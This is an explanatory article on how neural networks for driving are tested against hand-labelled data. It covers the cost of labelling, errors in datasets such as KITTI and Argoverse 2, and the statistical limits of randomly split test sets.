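# Hand-labelled test data for neural networks: what it costs, which learned rules it misses, and how labelled test inputs can be generated

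## How is a neural network tested, and where do the right answers come from?

Hand-labelled test data are inputs, such as photographs or video frames, for which people have supplied the correct answers. To test a trained neural network, engineers run it on these inputs and measure how far its outputs differ from the correct answers. The accuracy figures that developers quote, whether for networks that read handwriting or steer cars, usually come from such tests.

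### Networks and the rules they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, puts the sum through a simple fixed function and passes the outcome to neurons in the next layer. In a steering network, the first layer receives the pixel values of a camera image and the last layer outputs a single number, the steering angle. Networks vary widely in size. In *DeepXplore*, a paper on the automated testing of networks, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) worked with steering networks of 844 to 1,560 neurons and an image classifier, ResNet50, of 94,059.

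Training finds the weights. The procedure starts from random values, runs the network on examples that come with answers, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistakes. It then works out which way to nudge each weight so that the loss shrinks, and takes a small step that way:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and the procedure repeats the step many times. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes any such system by its architecture (how the neurons connect), its data, its task (the loss) and its learning rule (the update above). People choose all four, and the training procedure then sets the weights.

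Programmers write the rules of a conventional program as code, whereas machine learning infers its rules from data. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes this as a contrast between deduction and induction. The difference matters for testing because people can read code. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a fault that appears only when the input is one particular eight-digit hexadecimal number. A tester who tries random numbers has about one chance in four billion of triggering the fault on each attempt, but somebody who reads the program can find the faulty line.

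A network has no such line. Pei and colleagues call its rules "mostly unknown even to its developers". Nine years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". As Simon and colleagues point out, a researcher can record every weight at every step of training. But the parts interact in ways too complex for anyone to work out the rules from the weights.

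A learned rule is a regularity that the network acquired in training and uses to turn features of an input into an output. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) trained networks to predict steering angles and then mapped which parts of the image most affected the output. In one network, these were the lane markings, as one would hope, but also other vehicles and their shadows. Du and colleagues suspect that the network was partly following the car in front. "Steer where the car ahead steers" would be a learned rule, since nobody wrote it into the network. It works on most stretches of road but would presumably fail behind a car that is turning off.

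The term is a simplification, because it suggests a list of separate statements and networks don't divide up that neatly. Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular thing it detects. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat this mismatch as basic to their field and describe polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated features, and circuits, where many components carry out one computation together. To measure how many rules a test exercises, a tester therefore needs a countable substitute for rules.

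### Labels, test sets and oracles

A label is the answer recorded as correct for an input, such as a steering angle, a box around a car, or a class for every pixel. During training, the loss compares the network's outputs with the labels, and during testing, a similar comparison produces the score. Since a network can do well on examples it trained on and badly on others, developers keep some labelled inputs, called the test set, out of training. Many also reserve a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers.

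A common way to obtain a test set is to split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. Pei and colleagues criticise this practice but used it for one of their five datasets, training on a random 66% of 129,013 Android apps and testing on the rest. According to Ben Braiek and Khomh, a test score predicts performance in real use only if the labelled data are a representative sample of the problem, a condition that real-world projects often cannot meet.

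For a classifier, the usual score is accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the output matches the label. A steering angle is a continuous quantity that will hardly ever match exactly, so testers measure the size of the error. The standard choice is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (recorded angle − predicted angle)² )

where n is the number of frames. Some papers convert this back into something that looks like a percentage, and the result can mislead. Pei and colleagues define the "accuracy" of a steering network as one minus the mean squared error, and by that definition their three networks score between 99.91% and 99.96%. But steering angles on an ordinary road are mostly close to zero, and squaring a small number makes it smaller still. Du and colleagues had one badly trained network with an RMSE of 0.19, which they judged hardly better than answering "straight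 ahead" for every frame. On the one-minus-squared-error scale, that network would score 96.4%.

Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is right. The oracle for a program that sorts a list is easy to write, because anybody can check that the list is in order and that nothing is missing. There is no such check for the steering angle a network chooses from a picture of a street. If an engineer could write a formula for the right angle in any picture, there would be no need to train a network. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) treats the missing oracle as a central difficulty of the field, because nobody can specify the expected output in advance from first principles.

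A human labeller supplies the right answer for one input at a time. Testers have also tried other oracles, including a second network built for the same task, a required relation between the outputs for two related inputs, and the internal record of the simulator that drew the scene. Each can be wrong in its own way. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) notes, for example, that if several networks make the same mistake, a test that compares them will count it as correct.

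### Labels that a car records and labels that people draw

The amount of work needed to label driving data depends heavily on what the network is for. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two designs. In one, a perception network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel, and conventional software then decides how to drive. In the other, known as end-to-end driving, the network computes a steering command directly from the camera image.

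An end-to-end network needs a steering angle for each image, and a car can log that while somebody drives it. The best-known public example comes from Udacity, an online education company that ran an open self-driving challenge in 2016. Each frame of video from its camera car is labelled with the angle of the steering wheel at that moment. Du and colleagues explain that the angle comes from the car's internal data network. Pei and colleagues count 101,396 frames for training and 5,614 for testing.

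Those totals represent less driving than they suggest. Valiente, Zaman and colleagues (2019) report in *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* that the training frames come from five trips lasting 1,694 seconds in all, or about 28 minutes. Three cameras filmed at once, and only about a third of the frames come from the centre camera. At some 20 frames a second, neighbouring frames overlap heavily. The test frames, at the same rate, cover less than five minutes, and Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny weather in them. They do come from a separate video, however, so the official Udacity test set is not a random split of the training footage.

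The recorded angles are also less straightforward than they look. The side cameras view the road from where no driver sat, so their labels are interpolated from the centre camera's. The angles fluctuate slightly on straight stretches, which Ul Haq and colleagues attribute to natural human behaviour, and a network that holds the wheel perfectly still there is given a small error. According to Udacity's notes on a related release from October 2016, obstacles and construction sometimes forced the driver to change lanes. The unit is unclear too. Ul Haq and colleagues could find no official statement of it, so they follow earlier work in taking a value of 1 to mean 25 degrees. Valiente and colleagues plot the same values in radians, which would make it 57 degrees, while Du and colleagues describe the label as the inverse of the turning radius.

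A perception network needs labels drawn by hand. No instrument on an ordinary car records which pixels belong to a cyclist, so someone has to draw a box around each object in the image or outline the objects so that every pixel gets a class. A single frame of Udacity's size has 307,200 pixels. Unlike recorded labels, which are complete when the drive ends, drawn labels require work afterwards that grows with every frame and object and can be expensive.

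### What a recorded label leaves out

Cheap as they are, recorded labels have limits that drawn ones mostly escape. A box around a car is either in the right place or not, give or take a few pixels. A steering angle is one person's choice among several that would have been fine. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, put a rough number on this. They took about 96,000 recorded driving scenes, bent the human driver's path in many small ways and ran each variant in a simulation against the traffic on record. The search kept 2.61 million variants that passed checks for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and the like. That is about 27 acceptable paths per scene where the log had one, and the procedure stopped at 32. (Acceptable according to the simulator, that is, in which the other cars simply replay what they did on the day.)

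A test that measures distance from the human's path penalises a network for taking any of the other 27. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of rare driving situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, therefore uses trained raters. They looked at a critical moment in each scene and scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a breach of safety or law and one for needless braking. Across 19 entries to a public competition, the distance error and the raters' score agreed only loosely. One entry had among the smallest distance errors but scored well below most others with the raters, and another showed the reverse. So in hard cases the human's path was a free but poor label, and replacing it required more hand labelling.

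Comparing frame by frame also misses how errors add up. A network that pulls very slightly to the left in every frame has a tiny average error but ends up in the other lane. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two networks with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Ul Haq and colleagues tested three Udacity networks in more than 700 simulated scenarios. Large errors against the labels always came with a serious departure from the lane, but many departures happened without any large error.

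The other, more basic limit is that a recorded label exists only for a situation somebody drove through, and competent drivers avoid dangerous situations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that an expert rarely comes close to breaking a rule, so the logs hold almost no examples of that situation. No frame shows the right steering angle for a car with two wheels already on the roadside verge. Recording more driving helps less than one might expect. At Waymo, Bansal and Krizhevsky (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million recorded examples were not enough to train a robust driving network, and added artificial ones in which the car collided or left the road. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of logs for rare and difficult situations and, after people had checked the results, kept about 0.03% of the total.

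### The two complaints of 2017

Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana made two complaints about this way of testing. One is that labelling requires "prohibitively expensive human effort". They list driving and image classification among the affected tasks, but the case they argue in detail is malware, where even a security professional may have to run a suspicious file in a sealed-off environment to find out what it does. For driving, the complaint looks strong when people have to draw the labels by hand, but at first sight weak for the Udacity data that Pei and colleagues used, where the steering angles recorded during the drive serve as labels. It is somewhat stronger when a tester wants inputs that nobody has driven through, because those have no recorded angle.

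They argue that a test set chosen by a random split may exercise only a small part of the rules a network has learned. They illustrate this with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network labels any picture that strongly activates both as a car, even if it shows a face. A clown's red nose would expose the fault, but a random sample of faces is unlikely to include a clown. As evidence from real networks, they cite adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but which fool classifiers that score very well on random test sets.

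That evidence shows that a network can score highly and still make serious errors. It doesn't show that the errors lie in rules the test set never exercised, and the clown is a thought experiment. Testing that claim requires a measure of how much of the network a test set exercises. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input drives above a set threshold. They also proposed running several networks on the same input and looking for disagreement, which requires no labels. They had reason to combine the two, since a tester who adds thousands of unusual inputs to raise coverage would otherwise need to find the right answer for each one.

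## What does hand labelling of driving data cost, and how accurate is it?

Several teams that built driving datasets have published how long the labelling took, and a few researchers have rechecked old labels for mistakes. The labelling times help quantify the complaint that hand labelling costs too much. The rechecks give evidence of how accurate the labels are, which was not one of the two complaints of 2017. This section covers only labels that people draw, because steering angles are recorded automatically during the drive.

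### One frame, from the camera to the test set

Cityscapes, a dataset from 2016, consists of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, by Cordts, Omran and colleagues, describes how the team recorded several hundred thousand frames over several months of driving. They picked 5,000 of these by hand for detailed labelling, choosing them for their variety of objects, backgrounds and street layouts. Each is the twentieth frame of a 30-frame clip whose other frames are unlabelled. The team also adjusted the brightness and contrast of each picture separately, which made it less realistic but easier to label.

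Mapillary Vistas, a set of 25,000 street photographs, was selected more strictly, from about 140 million that members of the public had uploaded. Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues describe the selection in *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes*. They rejected pictures with strong motion blur or large reflections in the windscreen, and took only distinct views from any one sequence so that nobody would label the same scene twice. These rules are sensible for getting good labels, but they also remove some of the pictures that a car's vision system has to handle.

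In both projects, the annotator then traced polygons from back to front, typically starting with the sky and ending with whatever was nearest the camera. Each new polygon covers part of the ones behind it, so the annotator doesn't have to trace the same boundary twice and can draw the sky behind a tree as a single rough shape. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and the annotators chose from 30 classes. They gave anything they couldn't identify the class "void". Scoring ignores void pixels, so a network's output there doesn't affect its score.

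After each image for Mapillary Vistas was labelled, a colleague checked it and reported serious mistakes to the annotator. A second company, with an incentive to find errors, then re-examined a sample. The target was an accurate outline for at least 99% of objects, meaning that at least 97% of the outlined pixels belonged to the object and at least 97% of the object's pixels lay inside the outline. Neuhold and colleagues calculated how many accurate outlines they needed to find in a sample to be 99% confident that the work had met or missed the target. In 400 images, with around 344 objects of a given category, the work passed only if all 344 outlines were accurate. It failed if 335 or fewer were, and any number in between meant checking more images.

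### Labelling what the picture doesn't show

Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions need specialised datasets. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides one, with 4,006 images divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Parts of such scenes are unrecognisable even to a person, so the team drove every route again in clear daytime weather and used satellite positioning to match each difficult image with a clear one of the same place.

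The annotators first labelled the bad-weather image alone and left blank any pixel they couldn't assign with certainty. They then filled gaps and corrected mistakes using the clear picture and the video from which the bad-weather frame came. They presumably had the video because the clear picture, though it shows where the kerb runs, can't show a pedestrian who was only there on the foggy day. Both stages went through quality control, and anything still unclear stayed blank.

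ACDC includes a separate mask marking the pixels whose label changed between the two stages, which are those a person could not label correctly from the image alone. A tester can use the mask to check whether a network's confidence is suitably low at those pixels. The extra work also seems to make the labels more accurate. Another driving dataset, BDD100K, used the same labelling procedure for bad conditions as for good ones, and Sakaridis and colleagues report severe errors in the resulting labels.

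### Fitting a box to laser points

Many test vehicles also carry a lidar, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. It produces a 3D cloud of points, and labellers usually draw a box around the points that belong to each object. On a road, seven numbers define the box: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for the direction it faces.

*Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the hand labelling of recordings from a mobile robot, and the steps are much the same for a car. An annotator placed a rough box around an object's points, adjusted it in three flat projections of the point cloud, and compared it with the camera image. A checker then accepted the box or sent it back. Checkers also played through the sequence to look for boxes that jumped about or changed size, since real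 objects rarely do either. Sixteen annotators and four checkers took about eight months to finish some 170,000 frames.

To follow an object over time, the annotator also gives it an identity that stays the same from frame to frame. Teams rarely draw every box in a sequence. In *OmniHD-Scenes*, a 2024 driving dataset, a detection network proposed boxes for 5 frames out of 60, annotators corrected them and added identities, and software filled in the other frames by interpolation. So "hand-labelled" data can include many frames that no person labelled.

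Distant objects are the hardest to label because only a few laser pulses hit them. To deal with this, the annotators for *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a comparison of roadside scanners, began with frames in which the vehicle was clearly visible and took its dimensions from the manufacturer's specifications. They then dropped every frame with fewer than 40 points inside the box, because the outline was too vague to label consistently. This improved the remaining labels, but the published test no longer contains the sparse frames, where a detector is most likely to fail.

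### Hours and person-years

Drawing and checking the labels for a finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than 1.5 hours on average. Neuhold and colleagues report a similar figure for Mapillary Vistas, 94 minutes, including about 15 minutes of checking. Street scenes take longer to label than the everyday photographs in the COCO dataset because they contain more to label. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) gives an average of 4.1 seconds for saying what a COCO photograph shows and 10.1 minutes for labelling its pixels.

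Cordts and colleagues also produced coarser labels for another 20,000 images. Annotators had less than seven minutes per image to draw rough polygons, and their only rule was that a polygon must not include pixels of more than one class. This left about a third of the pixels unlabelled, mostly near the edges of objects and surfaces. Where a coarse label existed, it matched the fine one 97% of the time. The team used the coarse images only for training, though. Test labels that omit edges can't show whether a network locates the edge of the pavement correctly.

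An ACDC image took 3.3 hours, so the 2,000 images in its test set alone come to:

2,000 × 3.3 hours = 6,600 hours

That is more than three years' work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year. For continuous video the numbers get much worse. The Cityscapes camera recorded 17 frames a second, so labelling every frame of a single hour at the fine rate would take:

3,600 seconds × 17 frames × 1.5 hours = 91,800 hours

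or about 46 person-years. In fog or at night, at the ACDC rate, it would be about 101. Even the short Udacity test video would have needed some 5,600 hours of drawing at one hour a frame, the average that *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* gives for an older street dataset called CamVid.

Nobody labels every frame, and for the most part nobody needs to. At 50 kilometres an hour a car moves about 80 centimetres between one frame and the next, so the second picture adds very little to the first. Cordts and colleagues took their coarse images at least 20 seconds or 20 metres apart, and Sakaridis and colleagues used 20 seconds or 50 metres. But the test then doesn't measure what happens between labelled frames, so a network that detects a cyclist in one of them and misses her for the next half second still gets full marks.

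Annotators can also spread the work over many frames. For KITTI-360, a dataset of suburban drives, they labelled each stretch of street once in three dimensions, and software transferred the labels to every image. *KITTI-360* (2021) reports about three hours for a batch of some 240 frames, or 45 seconds a frame. At that rate the hour of video would take 765 hours instead of 91,800. The method most clearly works for buildings, kerbs and parked cars, which stay where they are while the camera drives past, whereas moving objects need labels that move with them.

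### Why rare and hard scenes cost the most

Images taken in bad weather took roughly twice as long to label, not counting the time for the second drive. But most of the work of getting a rare label goes into labelling other things, because a whole street scene takes an annotator an hour and a half to outline whether or not it contains anything a tester is interested in.

The 2,975 Cityscapes training images took about 4,460 hours to label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) lists 27,155 cars in the original labels, but only 171 trains. That works out to about ten minutes of labelling per car and 26 hours per train, although the same hours also covered every other object in the images. A tester who already has plenty of cars and wants to know how a network handles trains would still need about 26 hours of labelling for each train, unless somebody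 can pick out the frames with trains beforehand. Cordts and colleagues left the rarest classes out of the benchmark, which scores 19 of their 30 classes.

Searching the data before labelling it, as Waymo did for WOD-E2E, lowers the cost, but the search costs money too. Someone also has to decide what to search for, which is difficult when the test is meant to find failures nobody has thought of.

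### Seconds per box, and what they cost

Drawing boxes is much quicker than drawing outlines, but published times vary widely and depend on which steps they include. *DeepBbox* (2019) cites a median of 7 to 35 seconds to draw and verify a 2D box on an image, rising to 55 seconds when redrawing rejected boxes is included. In an experiment on pedestrians, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured 44 seconds per box in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Having a crowd of annotators confirm that the box contained a pedestrian took another 38 to 125 seconds, depending on how many people they asked and how often, so checking a box can take longer than drawing it.

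*The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) cites three times for putting a box around lidar points: about 114 seconds for an experienced annotator working by hand, about 30 seconds with help from a detection network, and 3.7 seconds when the annotator only clicks on each object and software builds the box. The 3.7-second figure comes from *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) and is for one well-known dataset. The same method took around 6 seconds on the researchers' own recordings, which came from poorer sensors.

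Labour estimates for a whole dataset depend heavily on the time assumed per box. *VRSO* (2024) applies the 3.7 seconds to the 12 million lidar boxes in the Waymo Open Dataset and gets 1,541 working days, or about six person-years. With the 114 seconds for unaided work, the estimate would be 190 person-years. Neither figure is a measurement of the time Waymo's annotators spent.

People can also label vehicles in 3D without a lidar. Nasihatkon, Resani and Mehrzadian (2025), in *ToosiCubix*, had users mark about ten features of a vehicle in an ordinary photograph, such as the points where the wheels touch the road, and computed a three-dimensional box from them. This took 67 to 70 seconds per vehicle. The direction and proportions of the boxes were good, but a single photograph does not show whether a car is small and near or large and far away. As a result, the boxes overlapped poorly with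 the existing labels, and Nasihatkon and colleagues say they are not accurate enough for full 3D labelling.

*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) cites prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 2D box from two large labelling companies, Scale AI and Appen, and adds 20% for quality control and fees. These figures are second-hand and cover images in general. Boxes in driving scenes probably cost close to the upper end, because many of the objects are small and half-hidden.

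For their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues hired a crowd-labelling provider in India for 5,000 hours at €4.50 per annotator-hour, which they describe as competitive by local standards. The whole job covered four datasets and cost €22,500. One of these was KITTI, a driving dataset of 7,481 labelled images. Three people searched each image for each of seven classes, two drew or corrected each box, and at least eleven voted on what was in it. Estimated from the times they recorded, this took roughly 1,000 hours for about 65,700 boxes, or just under a minute and about 7 cents per box. Even with eleven votes per box, that is below the lowest price Al-Hamadani gives. The difference presumably goes on management, software, profit and higher wages elsewhere.

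Mapillary Vistas used 69 professional annotators, who each finished about five images a day, and 11 of them did the first round of checking. Cordts and colleagues kept the fine labelling in-house to ensure quality, and a professional team labelled ACDC. So €4.50 an hour is probably a low estimate for such work. At that rate, the 2,000 ACDC test images would cost about €30,000 in pay, and the fully labelled hour of video about €413,000.

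Whether labelling is "prohibitively" expensive depends on what one wants to label. A fixed test set of a few thousand images is a serious expense for a university group but a small one for a car maker, even at ten times the Indian rate. A tester who wants to generate thousands of new scenes after every change to the network, and have people label each one, would have to spend far more. The 2017 complaint is much more convincing for this kind of testing than for the one-off test sets that most developers use.

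### How well two people agree

To measure how consistent their labels were, Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label the same 30 images independently, and put both versions through the usual checks. 96% of pixels had the same class in both versions, or 98% excluding pixels that either annotator had marked void.

This agreement is good, but the annotators had the same training and instructions, so they could make the same mistake. The percentage also mostly reflects large, easy areas such as road, buildings and sky. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high takes up about 0.05% of a Cityscapes image, so two annotators could disagree about forty of them and still agree on 98% of the pixels.

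Benchmarks therefore tend to use a stricter measure, intersection over union (IoU), which compares two regions:

IoU = area that lies in both regions ÷ area that lies in at least one

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose two outlines have the same shape and a length L, and one of them sits a distance d further along. Then

IoU = (L − d) ÷ (L + d)

If two annotators outline a lamp post 6 pixels wide and one outline is a single pixel too far to the left, the IoU is 5/7, or 0.71. Nobody would call that a labelling error, but a network that shifted its outline by one pixel on every such lamp post would lose 29 points of IoU on the class. For thin and distant objects, small differences in score between two good networks may therefore reflect little more than slight variations in how annotators drew the outlines.

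### The objects that KITTI left out

KITTI, recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe, dates from 2012, and researchers still use it to compare networks that detect cars and pedestrians. When Penquitt and colleagues had all its public images labelled afresh, the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60%. (The organisers keep the labels of the official test set secret, so these are the images that researchers use for training and for their own tests.)

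It would be wrong to conclude that KITTI's annotators overlooked a third of what was there. They had marked some regions of the images "don't care", meaning that these contained objects nobody had labelled, typically a distant row of parked cars. The new annotators labelled those regions too. How many errors one finds also depends on how small and how doubtful an object may be before it stops counting. Adding up the detailed counts that Penquitt and colleagues give for KITTI produces the following picture:

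| Objects counted | Missing from the original labels | Box in the wrong place | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visible objects | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 6,698 | 1,021 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, with a class probability of at least 80% | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| Tall and clear, and outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 2,112 | 478 |

The class probability comes from the annotators' votes. A box is "in the wrong place" if its IoU with the new box is between 0.1 and 0.5. By the formula above, a box of the right size must be off by at least a third of its length to count as misplaced.

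Penquitt and colleagues highlight the stricter count in the third row. The last row is perhaps the fairest to the original annotators, since it covers only large, clear objects in places where they meant to label everything. They missed 397 of these objects, equal to 1% of all the labels in the dataset, and misplaced the boxes for 2,112, or about 5%. So the most common error in the objects that matter most is a badly placed box. The headline figure of 60% mainly reflects small objects and a difference in conventions.

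Most individual mistakes are ordinary ones. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes 39 wrong labels in the part of KITTI that its researchers used for testing. They include vans labelled as cars, and boxes around objects that were completely hidden from the camera, although the laser data may have contained them. A network that uses only camera images gets a lower score for missing these hidden objects, even though they don't appear in the images.

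The new labels also have faults. Experts who checked 600 of the KITTI images found that the new labels still lacked 11.6% of the visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the original labels with every region counted. Of the 849 boxes that appeared only in the old labels, 594 were found on inspection to be real objects that the new annotators had missed. Eleven people voted on every box, but voting can settle what an object is only after somebody has noticed it.

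Software only partly solves the problem of finding labelling errors. On KITTI, the best method that Penquitt and colleagues tried was also the simplest. It runs a detection network and flags the unlabelled objects detected with the highest confidence. This found 62% of the errors, but 43% of its warnings were false alarms.

### What label errors do to a comparison

Developers often use a test set to decide which of two networks is better, and label errors affect that decision only if they favour one network. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detection networks against the old and the new labels and concluded that the rankings remained largely stable. That describes their results well for COCO and Pascal VOC, two sets of everyday photographs, but less well for the driving data.

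The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On KITTI, the network RT-DETR-L came first under the old labels with 78.5 but fell to 27.3 under the new ones. Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. On Cityscapes, where far fewer labels had changed, Grounding DINO still moved from fourth to second, and RT-DETR-L fell from first to third.

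The networks' training probably explains this. RT-DETR-L and two others had trained on KITTI's own labels, in which distant cars mostly go unmarked. Grounding DINO is a general detector that finds whatever a text prompt names. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that many of its apparent false alarms counted as correct detections under the new labels, while the KITTI-trained networks had adapted to the original ones. One could describe this adaptation as a learned rule to ignore small, distant cars. Presumably no annotator intended cars to be driven by that rule, but it follows from the labels, and networks that learn it score better on a test set labelled the same way.

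The three networks trained on KITTI kept their order, except that the last two were now tied. So the old labels were still good enough for choosing between networks with the same kind of training. They were unreliable for comparing networks trained on different data, and they gave little indication of how many of the visible objects any network would find.

### Boxes that are late or early

Three-dimensional labels also contain errors. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that its researchers had to relabel PandaSet, a public driving dataset, because many boxes did not line up with the camera images and some corresponded to no object. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious error, in which boxes around moving vehicles are misplaced by up to 2.5 metres.

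This error comes from the way a lidar scans. The scanner typically takes 100 milliseconds to sweep its surroundings, so it hits different objects at different moments, but a dataset gives all the boxes in a sweep the same time. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, a car covers 3 metres during one sweep. If the laser hits that car 30 milliseconds after the official time, an annotator who fits the box closely around the points, as instructed, places it 90 centimetres ahead of where the car was at the official time. If the laser hits the car before the official time, the box is too far back. When a vehicle carries several lidars, the same car can appear in two or three slightly different places, and Justo Miro and colleagues suspect that annotators picked one of them.

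To correct this, they estimated the speed, turning and acceleration of each labelled vehicle over the whole sequence. They used these estimates to move every laser point to where it would have been at the official time, then fitted a smooth path of boxes to the moved points. After correction, the boxes contained 18% to 30% more of these points. The pattern of errors also supports the explanation, since the errors lay mainly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, but did not depend on distance from the scanner.

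The 2.5-metre error is the extreme case. In Argoverse 2, one of the two public datasets in the study, the standard deviation of the error along the direction of travel was about 45 centimetres. Justo Miro and colleagues examined only ten sequences from each dataset because the correction takes a lot of computing. For Argoverse 2 they chose the ten with the fastest traffic, so the errors would be smaller in a town centre.

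Still, 45 centimetres is enough to affect a score. Some benchmarks count a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the label, and the strictest threshold *AutoExpert* lists is half a metre. Justo Miro and colleagues shifted the Argoverse 2 test labels at random, by amounts typical of the errors they had found, and the average precision of a detection network called VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This drop is about twice the 2.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous best method on the benchmark.

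That comparison shows how sensitive the score is to the position of the boxes. VoxelNeXt's lead may still be real, because its predecessor, which the experiment did not include, would presumably also have lost points on the shifted labels. The shifts also came from fast traffic and were added to any errors already in the labels.

The real errors are also harder to notice than the artificial ones. Random shifts lower a score because no network can predict them, but the timing errors are systematic. In the Argoverse 2 sequences, the boxes tended to sit ahead of the vehicles. If the same annotators label the training and test data in the same way, a network can learn to put its boxes too far forward and score well for doing so. The software that decides when to brake would then use a position that is wrong by up to a metre or two, and the test would not reveal the error.

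## Why can a random split leave learned rules untested?

Even if every label is right, a test can only check a network on the inputs in the test set. A random split gives a sound estimate of the network's average accuracy, but much less assurance about any particular rule the network has learned. The inputs that trigger the rule may be too rare to appear in the test set. A wrong rule may give the right answer for every input in the collection. And if the test inputs are near-copies of training inputs, a network can score well by memorizing the training inputs.

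### What a random split guarantees

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a large population, such as all the frames that a fleet of cars records in a year, and counts each of the network's answers as right or wrong. (For a steering network, "right" could mean within two degrees of the recorded angle.) The share of right answers is then an unbiased estimate of the network's accuracy on the whole population. If the tester repeated the draw many times, the results would average out to the true figure. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far off a single draw is likely to be:

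P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

ε = √( ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n )

For 5,614 inputs, the size of the Udacity test set, this comes to √(3.689 ÷ 11,228), or about 0.018. So if a network gets 95% of the test right, its true accuracy very probably lies within 1.8 percentage points of that. The bound holds for any network and any population. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

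The inputs must be independent, however, and Udacity's are not, because they come from less than five minutes of video. If only one frame per second counted as independent, there would be 281 independent frames and the margin would grow to 8.1 points. Even that margin is too small, since every frame shows the same trip in the same sunshine. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a study of driving benchmarks, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) account for this dependence by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes. They draw drives at random, allowing repeats, recompute the score 2,000 times and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

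The developers must also finish the network before they look at its test results. If they try 100 versions on the same test set and keep the best, the margin that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees grows from 1.8 to 2.7 points. Splitting the data again for each version is worse, because old test inputs end up in the training data. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study with people who build perception systems for cars, one practitioner complains that constant re-splitting leaves no valid data for testing.

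### Rules that few inputs trigger

If each input triggers a learned rule with probability p, the chance that n independent inputs include no example of it is

(1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the Udacity numbers, treating the frames as independent for the sake of the arithmetic.

| How often an input triggers the rule | Expected in 101,396 training frames | Expected in 5,614 test frames | Chance of none in the test set | Test inputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
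|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 5.6 | 0.4% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.56 | 57% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 | 95% | 300,000 |

If a rule's trigger appears in one frame in 10,000, the network gets about ten training examples of it, which may be enough to learn the rule. But the test set more likely than not contains none. To have a 95% chance of including one, a tester would need about 30,000 inputs, or roughly 3 ÷ p for a trigger with frequency p. Labelling every pixel in 30,000 street scenes would take 45,000 hours at the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image.

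The problem is smaller when the test set is a larger share of the data. Udacity's is about 5% of the total. If a developer sets aside a random 20%, the chance of missing all ten examples of a rule falls to 0.8^10, or 11%, and the chance of missing all of a hundred is negligible. This weakens the complaint in *DeepXplore* that a random test set may exercise only a small subset of the learned rules, because a random split will almost always include some inputs that trigger a rule learned from many separate examples.

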